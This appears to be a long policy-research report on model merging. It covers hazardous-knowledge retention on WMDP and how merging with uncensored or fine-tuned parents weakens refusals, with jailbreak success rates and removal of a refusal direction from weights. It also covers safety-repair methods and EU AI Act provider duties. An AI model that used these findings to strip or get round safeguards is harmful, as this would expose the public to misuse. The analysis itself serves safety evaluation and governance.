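The only published sweep to measure hazardous knowledge across a range of merges used WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing gets about 25%. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), 1,273 questions are about biology and 408 are about chemistry. The rest are about cybersecurity.

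WMDP tests knowledge that has both legitimate and dangerous uses, not whether a model can help someone carry out an attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) suggests using a high score as a flag for fuller evaluation, for example by biosecurity experts. Many models would now be flagged, since the four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions.

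Hu and colleagues tested nine merges of each of two models, with the instruction-tuned version's share rising from 10% to 90%.

| Model | Base version | Range of the nine merges | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.2% | 57.2–58.8% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 60.7–62.5% | 58.4% |

The merges clearly kept their parents' hazardous knowledge. They may also have slightly exceeded it, since all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored higher than both parents. With 3,668 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so any single difference could be due to chance. The consistency suggests a small real effect, though neighbouring merges have nearly the same weights, so their scores aren't independent evidence. Even if the effect is real, a gain of a point or two on a multiple-choice test would make little difference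 to an attacker.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether merging can combine hazardous skills, because both parent models in each pair came from the same developer and neither specialized in anything dangerous.

### The public-base-model argument

Hu and colleagues argue that merges like theirs create no new risk because the base model is already public, so anyone who wants its hazardous knowledge can download it. They call the base model the "safety floor" and conclude that a merge with its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

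This claim is mostly right for the merges they tested, but the word "inherently" goes too far. Their main finding is that a merge can be more accurate than both parents, and there is no obvious reason why that would apply only to harmless subjects. Some of their merges scored above the base model on WMDP. All nine Qwen merges also did slightly worse than the base model on a test of avoiding toxic language, scoring 57.8 to 59.3 against the base model's 60.3.

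A merge can also be easier to use than the base model, which tends to continue a text instead of doing what the user asks. In one test, the Gemma base model followed 19% of the instructions, while the merge with 90% of the instruction-tuned weights followed 76%. The instruction-tuned model, which is also public, followed 77%, so the merge's usefulness isn't new either. However, the merge could offer that usefulness without all of the original safeguards, which would be new.

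The argument fails for specialists trained on new data, because their abilities needn't be present in the base model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The fine-tuning improved the model's performance, especially in biology, although on average it still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. The study didn't test merging, but it shows that people can make models more capable than the public base model they start from.

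Suppose a base model scores 40% on a set of hazardous tasks and a specialist scores 70%. A merge that keeps three-quarters of the specialist's 30-point gain scores 62.5%. That the base model is already public doesn't show that the extra 22.5 points are safe.

Comparing the merge with the specialist instead could repair the argument when the specialist is also public, because a merge that only keeps the specialist's skill then adds little risk. If the specialist was private, the merge may be the first public model with that skill. If the merge combines skills from two specialists, no single parent model is a fair comparison.

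A better standard is the best alternative people can already get. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses this standard. The company tested other open models on biology and found that on most evaluations at least one already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. It concluded that the release probably wouldn't greatly advance open models' biology capabilities. For a merge, the alternatives include using all of its public parents together.

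### The recombination argument

The argument that merging could recombine dangerous skills has three premises: the skills already exist in separate models, merging preserves them, and the combination helps an attacker more than either skill alone.

There is decent evidence that models with hazardous capabilities exist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, reports on a detailed assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. But many biological tools, such as models of protein sequences, have different architectures from chatbots, so nobody could average their weights with a chatbot's. A language model could still operate such a tool as a separate program. In cybersecurity, the models are more often compatible. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025)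 describes several security specialists made from common base models, including a family that its makers designed for offensive work and left uncensored.

It is less certain whether merging preserves dangerous skills. The general evidence suggests that it often preserves a large part of them, particularly in big instruction-tuned models, but there appears to be no published test of merged specialists on offensive cyber or hazardous biology tasks. *Primus* covers security knowledge but not attacks. The nearest result in biology involves a harmless task. In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval*, Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) merged specialists that search for relevant medical documents, and the merged models consistently did better than models trained on all the data at once.

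A direct test would compare the base model, each specialist, the merged model, and the specialists used together without merging, on tasks that need one skill and tasks that need both. The evaluators would have to keep the merged model secure, because a positive result would mean they had made a dangerous model.

Whether the last premise holds depends on the task. Consider a hypothetical project with two steps, each needing a different skill. Each of two specialist models succeeds at its own step 90% of the time and at the other step 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, either specialist completes the project with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. A merged model that has lost some of each skill, and succeeds at each step 80% of the time, completes it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

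In this example, the merge would be more useful than either specialist if it completed each step more than about 42% of the time, so even heavy losses from merging wouldn't make it harmless. The calculation doesn't apply if both parents have the same skill, or if the real obstacle is something a model can't provide, such as materials or practical laboratory experience. It also assumes that the merge can connect the two steps, which the adapters in Chen and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to do.

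### Running the parents side by side

Anyone who can merge two models already has both, and could use each for what it does best. In the example, that gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is better than the merge.

Gilestro compared merging with sending each question to the specialist model trained for it. On hard puzzles, the specialists together scored 0.50 and the 7-billion-parameter merge scored 0.41. On easy puzzles, the merge did as well as the specialists. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gap on hard puzzles was wider, with the specialists scoring 0.33 and the merge 0.17.

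Models can even work together on a single sentence. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score. A program can run the base model and all the specialists at once and combine their scores:

combined score = base score + Σ (specialist's score − base score)

*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) points out that this is the same formula as task arithmetic, applied to the models' outputs instead of their weights. The results won't be identical, because a model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. With three specialists, the program must run four models for every token and hold four times as many weights in memory.

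The objection is convincing for skilled attackers with good hardware, who gain little from a merge and may lose some ability. It is weaker for people who don't know enough to divide a problem into parts and choose a model for each. Some tasks also can't be divided neatly. Akiba and colleagues give examples of questions that need both arithmetic and knowledge of Japanese culture, and expect an English mathematics model would often fail on them even with a translation. A merged model is also a single file that someone can run on cheaper hardware and share.

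Even if this objection is right, regulators still have a problem, because testing two public models separately will miss any danger they pose together, whether or not anyone merges them. The objection does suggest that much of the added risk arises when the second specialist model is published, before any merge.

### How far interference limits the risk

The losses from merging matter more on longer tasks. If the hypothetical project had ten steps, five for each skill, the two specialists used together would complete it about 35% of the time and the merged model about 11%. Either specialist alone would almost never complete it.

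Merging can also fail when the parent models conflict. Gilestro merged 39 pairs of specialists, and most of the damage occurred in pairs that had learned contradictory conventions, such as one parent answering "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". Differences in the parents' weights did not reliably predict which merges would fail. In another experiment, three lines of models learned new skills over six rounds. When the lines were merged with one another after every round, their average accuracy eventually fell to 0.27, compared with 0.80 for models that never merged.

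But a person can throw away a bad merge. The lines finished at 0.79 when Gilestro allowed them to reject merges that didn't help. Akiba and colleagues likewise tried 1,000 combinations of settings before choosing their best weight merge.

Such a search needs a quick way to tell good merges from bad ones. Mathematics problems have known answers, and a program can often check whether a cyber exercise succeeded. In biology, a multiple-choice test can measure knowledge, but testing whether a model's laboratory advice works requires an experiment. Interference is therefore probably less of a barrier to merging cyber skills than to merging practical biology skills.

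## What merging does to refusals and other safeguards

A merge can make a model more dangerous without adding any skill or knowledge. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, often ones the models are able to fulfill. If merging weakens the effect of that training, abilities the model already had become easier to use.

Ma and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more willing to comply with harmful requests, with little loss of ability, by removing a single direction associated with refusing from its weights. Its compliance rate on harmful requests rose from 20% to 64%, while its score fell from 80% to 79% on school mathematics and from 74% to 73% on general knowledge. Merging can have a similar effect. In the merges that Hu and colleagues tested, scores for avoiding toxic language fell to about the base models' level, while hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

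### Safety training as a change in weights

Safety training changes a model's weights, like any other fine-tuning. If that change is s, averaging a chat model with its base model, which never had the training, leaves only s/2. If one of three parents has lost s completely, an equal average keeps two-thirds of it. But if all the parents are fine-tunes of the same chat model and still contain s, the average contains s in full.

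Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, before any merge. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful responses to one set of dangerous requests rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. Someone who downloads a mathematics model for a merge may therefore be getting one whose safeguards are already weaker.

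Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so a model with half of s won't necessarily refuse half as often. Earlier research cited by Ma and colleagues found that refusing depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, and on roughly one direction in the values that pass between a model's layers. A safeguard that narrow could survive a large change to other weights but fail after a small change to the ones it depends on.

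In an early study of merging, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that merging one unsafe model with safe ones can make the result unsafe. According to Ma and colleagues, Hammoud's team sent the models fixed harmful prompts and used a classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the answers. To address the problem, the team optimised each merge afresh using artificial safety examples.

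### The 2026 benchmark of skill-merged models

Ma and colleagues tested how much an unsafe parent model increases a merged model's harmful answers, and whether a benign parent can increase them too. They took three instruction-tuned models and added to each the task vector of either a mathematics specialist or a public "uncensored" version of the same model. Using four merging methods and five coefficients, they made 120 merged models. They gave each one 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers flagged it. The researchers also labelled 100 answers by hand, and this rule matched their labels 84% of the time.

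The table shows the share of harmful answers from models merged with task arithmetic. With one task vector, a coefficient of 1 reproduces the specialist, and a coefficient of 0.6 produces a mixture of 60% specialist and 40% starting model.

| Starting model | Unmerged | Maths, 0.6 | Maths, 1 | Uncensored, 0.2 | Uncensored, 0.6 | Uncensored, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
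| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

Merging a model with an uncensored one weakens its safeguards, and the effect grows with the uncensored model's share. A 20% share made almost no difference to Llama, but a 60% share nearly doubled its harmful answers. The merging method hardly mattered, since the results of the four methods were within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

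Mistral, which had the weakest safety training, became less safe even when merged with the mathematics specialist. Qwen and Llama seemed to become safer when merged with it, but Ma and colleagues attribute this largely to how they scored the answers. Much of the apparent improvement came from requests for copyrighted text, where the classifiers had flagged answers that HarmBench's official check for verbatim copying cleared. A harmless parent can also mildly damage a well-trained model. Merging Qwen with a version fine-tuned on general instructions raised its rate of harmful answers from 20% to 28%.

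These tests used plain requests, but real attackers try jailbreaks, which are prompts written or computed to get round a model's refusals. Ma and colleagues took a sample of 50 requests and ran an automated search for extra text that would make the model comply. Harmful answers rose from 10% to 28% for the Qwen mathematics merge with a coefficient of 0.6, and from 6% to 12% for the corresponding Llama merge. The gap between Qwen and Llama was much wider with a handful of well-known jailbreak templates, which worked 66% to 76% of the time on Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% of the time on Llama's.

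The most striking case was a mathematics merge of Gemma-2-9B. It gave harmful answers to only 2% of plain requests, the lowest rate among the six starting models the team covered, so a merging party that tested only plain requests would have judged it the safest. Under the template attack, it gave harmful answers to 60%.

Merging didn't cause that weakness, though, since the template attack already worked on the unmerged Gemma 64% of the time and on the unmerged Qwen2.5-7B 76% of the time. The clearest exception is Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The attack worked on it 16% of the time before merging and 14% after a merge with a mathematics specialist, but 72% after a merge with an uncensored version. With 50 requests per test, differences of a few points mean little, but a 56-point rise is very unlikely to be chance.

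### A merge that refuses more and recognises less

Safeguards include screening messages as well as refusing them, and a model that screens messages has to tell a slightly risky question from a very dangerous one. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two in equal parts, using four different methods.

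| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Parent trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the ability to rate harm. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model.

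The two task vectors were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0.011), so the training runs hadn't pushed the weights in opposite directions. But the refusal parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the rating parent on about 9,000, and the refusal training moved the weights four to five times as far in every layer. TIES makes such an imbalance worse because it favours large changes. It resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favour of the refusal parent.

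Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal parent on only 9,000 examples. With plain averaging, the merged model's ratings were still correct only 10.5% of the time, which suggests that the size of the change doesn't fully explain the loss. DARE with TIES raised this to 20.0%, but the resulting model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The smaller training set also made the refusal parent weaker at refusing before merging, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the size of the change from that of the strength of the behaviour.

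The ratings should also be read with caution because most of the scores are far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four levels. Many answers were probably not valid ratings, in which case the merges may have lost the tendency to give a rating more than the ability to judge. The result would be the same for someone using the model as a screening tool. The study shows that a merge can pass a refusal test after losing another safeguard, but it covers only one small model and one pair of parents, always in equal shares, which is too narrow to establish how common such a loss is.

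### Merges that kept their safeguards

In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that merging caused hardly any loss of safety when nobody attacked the model. They fine-tuned six safety-trained chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, separately on five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of mathematics. They merged each chat model's fine-tunes in pairs, which gave ten merges per chat model, and sent the merges harmful requests from the public AdvBench set without any jailbreak. The average rate of harmful compliance ranged from 0.0 for the two groups of merges built from Llama 2 to 0.04 for the two worst groups. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures are fractions or percentages, so the worst average is at most 4%.

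Zhe and colleagues' results differ from those of Hammoud's and Ma's teams mostly because the parent models were different. Zhe's team trained its parents with only a single pass through each dataset, and they still refused almost all harmful requests before the merge. Each parent therefore kept most of s, and so did their average. None of the parents was uncensored, and none of the chat models was as weakly protected as Mistral in the other benchmark. Ma and colleagues' mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama, which also combined a harmless specialist with a well-trained model, didn't become less safe on plain requests either.

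The test requests probably account for much of the rest. Ma's Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 19.5% of the HarmBench requests before merging, even though two classifiers had to agree that an answer was harmful. Zhe's chat models started close to zero on AdvBench. The two studies used different generations of Qwen models, but merging can't have caused a gap that existed before it. HarmBench also includes some kinds of request, such as those for copyrighted text, where the classifiers flagged answers that were arguably harmless.

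The merging method is a less likely explanation. Both teams used task arithmetic, and the other methods gave nearly the same results in Ma's benchmark. In Choudhary's study, the method mattered greatly when the two parents had training sets of the same size, but those parents had learned quite different behaviours, and merging them meant sacrificing one or the other.

Together, the studies suggest that a merge of lightly fine-tuned, well-protected related models will usually keep refusing plainly worded harmful requests. The risk of losing a safeguard rises if one parent has lost its safety training, if the starting model was weak, or if only one parent has the safeguard.

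### Repairing safeguards by merging

Several methods instead use merging to restore safety. SafeMERGE repairs a single fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. It needs the fine-tune's adapter, the base and chat versions of the original model, and a second adapter trained on safe answers to harmful prompts.

For each layer, the program first subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's, which gives a rough picture of what safety training changed:

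V = W_chat − W_base

It then projects the fine-tune's change, ΔW_f, onto V, which keeps the part of the change that lies along the safety directions, and computes the cosine similarity ρ between the projected change and the original one. A high ρ means that the fine-tuning stayed close to those directions. If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the program treats the layer as unsafe and mixes in the safety adapter's change, ΔW_s:

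ΔW_merged = α ΔW_f + (1 − α) ΔW_s

The best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.9, so the fine-tune supplied most of the mixture. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the program altered 29 of the 64 adapter layers.

The table shows what this did for four chat models that Djuhera and colleagues had fine-tuned on school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE | Maths score, after fine-tuning → after SafeMERGE |
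|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% → 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% → 78.4% |

Three of the four models ended up safer than the ones they came from, and none lost much mathematical skill. Using TIES for the mixing step, however, mostly undid the fine-tuning, and for Llama-3.1 it brought the maths score back down to 74.2%.

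The method takes little compute. Djuhera and colleagues trained their safety adapters on between 100 and 2,500 examples, and one adapter can serve many fine-tunes of the same chat model. If each example has 500 tokens, ten passes through 2,500 of them take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on an 8-billion-parameter model, less than a millionth of the reference model's pre-training compute. The layer tests and the mixing run on an ordinary processor.

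The team chose the threshold and the mixing share using the same requests they reported results for. Other researchers in this area do the same, and a check on held-out data for one model gave consistent results. The team tested only plain requests, not jailbreaks. They repaired individual fine-tunes but did not try repairing merges of several specialist models from different people.

Simpler methods don't choose which layers to merge. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task, without extra safety data. Djuhera and colleagues had mixed results with a variant. It cut Llama-3.1's harmful answers from 28.3% to 13.5% with little loss of performance, but Qwen-2.5's maths score fell from 77.0% to 65.7%, because blending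 in the whole original model also dilutes what the model learned in fine-tuning. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) combines a specialist model's task vector with one for safety training. This made Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance substantially safer, with little or no loss of expertise.

Medicine also needs safeguards that refusal tests don't measure. A model that advises doctors should get its facts right and express doubt when warranted. Song and Zheng consider ensuring that a merge preserves both abilities an open problem.

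### How the repairs fare on the newer benchmark

Ma and colleagues tested a modified version of SafeMERGE that deletes the fine-tune's changes in suspect layers, instead of mixing in a safety adapter as the published method does. When they applied it to the merge of Qwen2.5-7B with an uncensored model at a coefficient of 0.6, it deleted the changes in 57 of 339 layers.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreak templates | Maths score |
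|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 76% | 80% |
| Merge with uncensored model | 46.0% | 72% | 80% |
| After the SafeMERGE variant | 16.5% | 74% | 81% |
| After SubSafe-Merge | 18.2% | 76% | 80% |

The repair was complete on plain requests but had no effect under the template attack, because the unmerged model was already that weak. This kind of repair removes what the merge added, so it can't make the merged model more resistant to attack than the model it started from.

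SubSafe-Merge, the last row, is Ma and colleagues' own method. It estimates the directions involved in refusing by comparing a chat model with an uncensored copy, then removes the part of every task vector that lies along them. It needs no harmful or safety data. 99% of the uncensored model's task vector lay along those directions, compared with 0.1% of the mathematics specialist's, so the method could remove almost all of the first and leave the second nearly unchanged.

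This only works well if the uncensored parent lost its refusals in the same way as the copy used for the comparison. Another public model, uncensored by further fine-tuning, overlapped with the refusal directions by only 0.1%, no more than an ordinary skill does. Merging it into Qwen raised harmful answers to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced them only to 45%. With a third model, which overlapped by 32%, SubSafe-Merge reduced the rate from 62% to 42%. Ma and colleagues checked six public uncensored versions of this Qwen model, and only one had a high overlap. Scanning the weights of candidate parents can therefore catch some unsafe ones, but a clean scan is no evidence that a parent is safe. Sending the parent a few hundred harmful requests is a better check.

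### Why testing the parents doesn't certify the merge

Testing the parent models still gives useful information about the merged model. In Ma's task-arithmetic merges, the merged model's rate of harmful answers to plain requests was nearly always between the starting model's rate and the specialist's, or very close to one of them. A merging party that rejected every parent with a high rate of harmful answers would have avoided the worst results.

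But this pattern comes from one benchmark, and it has exceptions. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that parent models that each pass safety checks can yield an unsafe merge. Certifying the parents would also have missed the collapse in Choudhary's study. The rating parent was right 77% of the time and the merge 13% at best, a drop that an evaluator could not have predicted from the rating parent's score or the refusal parent's results.

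It is also unclear which merge the parents' test results are supposed to cover. Qwen merges of the same two parents gave harmful answers 27% to 60% of the time, depending on the coefficient. Nobody can test every possible merge in advance, so the model to test is the one someone releases, and whoever merged it has it first.

For refusals, that test is within a hobbyist's reach. Generating 400 answers of 512 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about

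2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (400 × 512) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP,

or some 45,000 times the arithmetic of the merge itself, but only about ten seconds' work for an A100 at full speed. In practice it takes minutes, plus the time to classify the answers. Jailbreaks cost more. Ma and colleagues' automated search took about three and a half minutes per request, or three hours for 50 requests on one graphics card, although the public templates were far quicker and, against most of their models, more effective. Few hobbyists could test a merge for hazardous capabilities as well.

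## Who counts as the developer of a merged model

Someone has to be responsible for testing a merged model's final weights, and there are several candidates. Suppose a company trains the 8-billion-parameter reference model and publishes its weights. Three strangers fine-tune it, one on German text, one on home-repair manuals, and one to make it refuse fewer requests. A pseudonymous user merges the three fine-tunes in equal parts by task arithmetic and uploads the result to a public hub. A small firm in Vienna downloads it and sells an app that advises people on repairs and cleaning. The app tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas, and the customer is hospitalized.

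### Five candidates

| Candidate | Control over the merged weights | Could it foresee the result? | Could it test the merge? | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | None after release | Merges in general, but not this one | Yes, if it knew about it | Yes |
| Fine-tuners | Each supplied one parent | Hardly | Only simple tests | Rarely |
| Merging party | Chose the parents and coefficients | Partly, from the parents' model cards | Refusals, but few hazardous capabilities | Probably not |
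| Hub | Can remove the file | No | Only by automatic scans | Yes |
| Firm | Chose this model and can replace it | Yes, for its own product | Yes, for its own product | Usually |

The merging party had the most control, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest that control over a model's weights may be an important factor when it's unclear who modified the model. But the merging party is also the hardest to find and probably has the least money.

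In the legal paper *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue for putting duties on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost. For risks already in a base model, that is usually its developer, because one company can act at the source instead of a thousand companies acting downstream. For a danger that first appears in a merge, the same argument favors putting duties on those closer to the merge, because the base developer would have to find the merged model before testing it. The merging party can run a refusal test in minutes, and the firm whose app uses the merged model can easily ask the app about cleaning products.

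Hacker and Holweg propose that the base developer test its model under general conditions and that whoever adapts the model test it for its intended use. The merging party in this case had no particular use in mind, and only the firm knew that customers would ask about household chemicals.

A Chinese case also points towards the firm. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the prosecution of the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, for producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because parts they had added around it had led it to produce the material. An investigator in Vienna could check for this by asking the merged model the same question with and without the firm's instructions.

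The firm is a good candidate for the developer when its product causes the harm. Naming the firm doesn't help when the danger is that anyone can download the weights and use them for an attack, because the attacker doesn't need the firm's product, and only the merging party and the hub can keep the file offline.

### The EU definition, clause by clause

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. The merged model is presumably general-purpose, since its base model exceeded the threshold for that class by a factor of about seven.

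The pseudonymous user arguably developed the merged model by choosing its parents and coefficients. But a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if they have changed the model significantly. The user's change probably doesn't meet the one-third criterion, although it could still count as significant under a case-by-case assessment. The rest of the definition of a provider matters only if the change is significant.

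Nobody had the model developed for them, either. The European Commission gives the example of a collaborative that has a model developed by several people or organisations. The coordinator is then usually the provider. An online group that planned the merge and asked members to produce the three fine-tunes might fit this example. The three strangers don't fit it, because they never agreed to anything and may not know that the merge exists.

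Uploading a model to a public hub for the first time counts as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it, wherever the uploader lives. In the guidelines' example, the provider is whoever developed and uploaded the model, and hosting the file doesn't make the hub the provider.

The guidelines don't discuss pseudonyms. A pseudonym is probably a "name", since otherwise anyone could escape the Act by not giving their legal name. The firm might also meet this part of the definition. Under the Act, a company that puts its own brand on a high-risk AI system takes on the provider's duties, and Hacker and Holweg would extend this rule to general-purpose models. In their example, a business called Prompt Company becomes a provider if it calls its model "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it calls it "UnicornGPT". A court might reject this extension, since the Act's rule covers only high-risk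 systems. Extending the rule would also make the firm's duties depend on a marketing decision that has no effect on the model's safety.

The user's best defence is that a model reaches the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", though giving a model away can still be commercial. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a Hugging Face community article, looks for guidance in the Commission's Blue Guide, which considers how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is like and what the supplier intends, and generally excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act likewise doesn't treat free and open-source software as commercial if its maker earns no money from it, though that law probably doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act. Someone who uploads one merge for fun is probably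 outside the definition, but someone who publishes a merge every week to attract consulting clients may well be inside it.

If the user uploaded the merged model only as a hobby, the upload may not have placed it on the market, and the firm's app may have been its first commercial supply in the EU. But the firm neither developed the model nor had it developed. On a literal reading, no one then meets the whole definition, because the user who developed the model did not market it.

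In one situation, the guidelines make a company the provider of a model it didn't develop. This happens when the upstream developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a product and sells it there. A sentence on a merge's model card excluding the EU market could therefore shift the provider's duties to that company, at least if the merge counts as a new model. The Commission could extend this rule to hobby uploads, but the guidelines don't.

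The result could also differ if the firm had merged the models itself for its own staff. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank on regulation, explains that purely internal use of a modified model generally creates no model-provider duties, even after a significant change. The exception doesn't cover systemic-risk models, uses that affect people's rights, or processes essential to a service for others. CERRE warns that a back-office model can gradually become essential to such a service.

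### What a merging party could document

If a user who merges models does become a provider, its duties cover only the modification, which it can document better than many fine-tuners can document theirs. It can name the exact version of each parent model, the merging method and the coefficients, and publish the configuration file it gave to MergeKit. Anyone with the same parents could then rebuild the model, though for DARE they would also need the random seed. The user could also include any test questions it used to choose the recipe, and test results for the final weights.

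Whoever merges the models can't describe training data they never had, but they could link to whatever the fine-tuners published and state what is missing. The guidelines similarly allow providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 to leave gaps about training data if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps. The guidelines don't extend this to merges, but it would suit them well.

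A copyright policy is meant to ensure that a developer respects copyright holders who have opted out of having their work used for training, so it is an odd requirement for a user who merges models without collecting any text. The user could at most promise to reject parent models whose makers don't describe their training data. That would rule out many parents, because so many model cards on the Hub are sparse.

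The open-source exemptions don't solve this problem. They remove most of the documentation requirements and the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which a merging party could easily meet. They still require a copyright policy and a summary of training data, which it can hardly produce at all. The European Commission keeps these two requirements because, it reasons, an open licence doesn't reveal much about the data.

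To qualify for the exemption, the user must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. Describing the limitations properly requires some testing, so even an exempt merge should have test results to report in its model card.

The model must also be free in a fairly strict sense. The exemptions don't apply if people must pay for access or let their personal data be collected (except for security) to use the model, or if the model is offered only on a website with paid advertisements. Optional paid support and sales between microenterprises are allowed. A merging party with a donation page probably still qualifies, though the guidelines don't mention donations.

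### Who answers when nobody becomes a new provider

Most merges won't make anyone a new provider. The guidelines don't specify who is then responsible for the modified model. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider must still keep the model compliant, even though it didn't make the change. The exception is a modified model that a licensee markets under its own name or trademark.

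This reading has the practical advantage that someone is always responsible for keeping the documentation up to date. As Orrick points out, fine-tuning can give a model new biases and risks, and the Act's transparency rules achieve little if nobody records those changes. The base developer is also the easiest party to identify.

But this reading is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which count later development as part of a model's lifecycle only when it is done by the provider or on its behalf. The European Commission adds that "different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model", which plainly covers a merge made by someone unconnected to the provider.

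The original provider may also not know about the merge. According to CERRE, the Act doesn't appear to require someone who modifies an AI system to tell the original provider, and Orrick finds no such duty for people who modify models. Even a developer that monitored the model hubs would struggle to keep up. Alibaba's Qwen family was gaining roughly 200 derivatives a day in mid-2026. If updating the documentation for each one took an hour, Alibaba would need 25 people working eight-hour days.

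Orrick suggests that providers solve the problem by contract. A licence could limit what customers may change and require them to report modifications, allow audits and cover any fines they cause. That could work for a company with a few hundred paying customers, but it works badly for open weights. A licence that restricts modification too much no longer counts as free and open-source, so the developer would lose its exemptions. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on uses that pose a significant risk to the public, but a developer can't audit someone who modifies the model under a pseudonym.

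The more natural reading is that the base developer is responsible for the model it released, and nobody has model duties for the change. Hacker and Holweg find that kind of result unacceptable, and give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the new risk, because the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning and a hateful chatbot isn't a high-risk system. They conclude that some modifiers must count as providers. Their example is a good argument for changing the rules, but it doesn't show that the current guidelines fill the gap.

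The firm in Vienna still has duties for its app as an AI system. These are light for a repair adviser, and the main one is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. If the firm sold the same model as a tool for ranking job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and need much more information about the model. The Act expects suppliers of components to provide such help under a written agreement, but the firm would find it difficult to arrange one with someone whose real name it doesn't know. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider, but the firm can't use this right if the merge has no provider.

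### Product liability with several parents

The guidelines apply only to the AI Act and don't determine who must compensate the injured customer. That depends partly on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026 and which explicitly covers software and AI. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products that kill or injure people, damage consumers' property or destroy their data. This includes the customer's injury but not discrimination or defamation, which national law governs.

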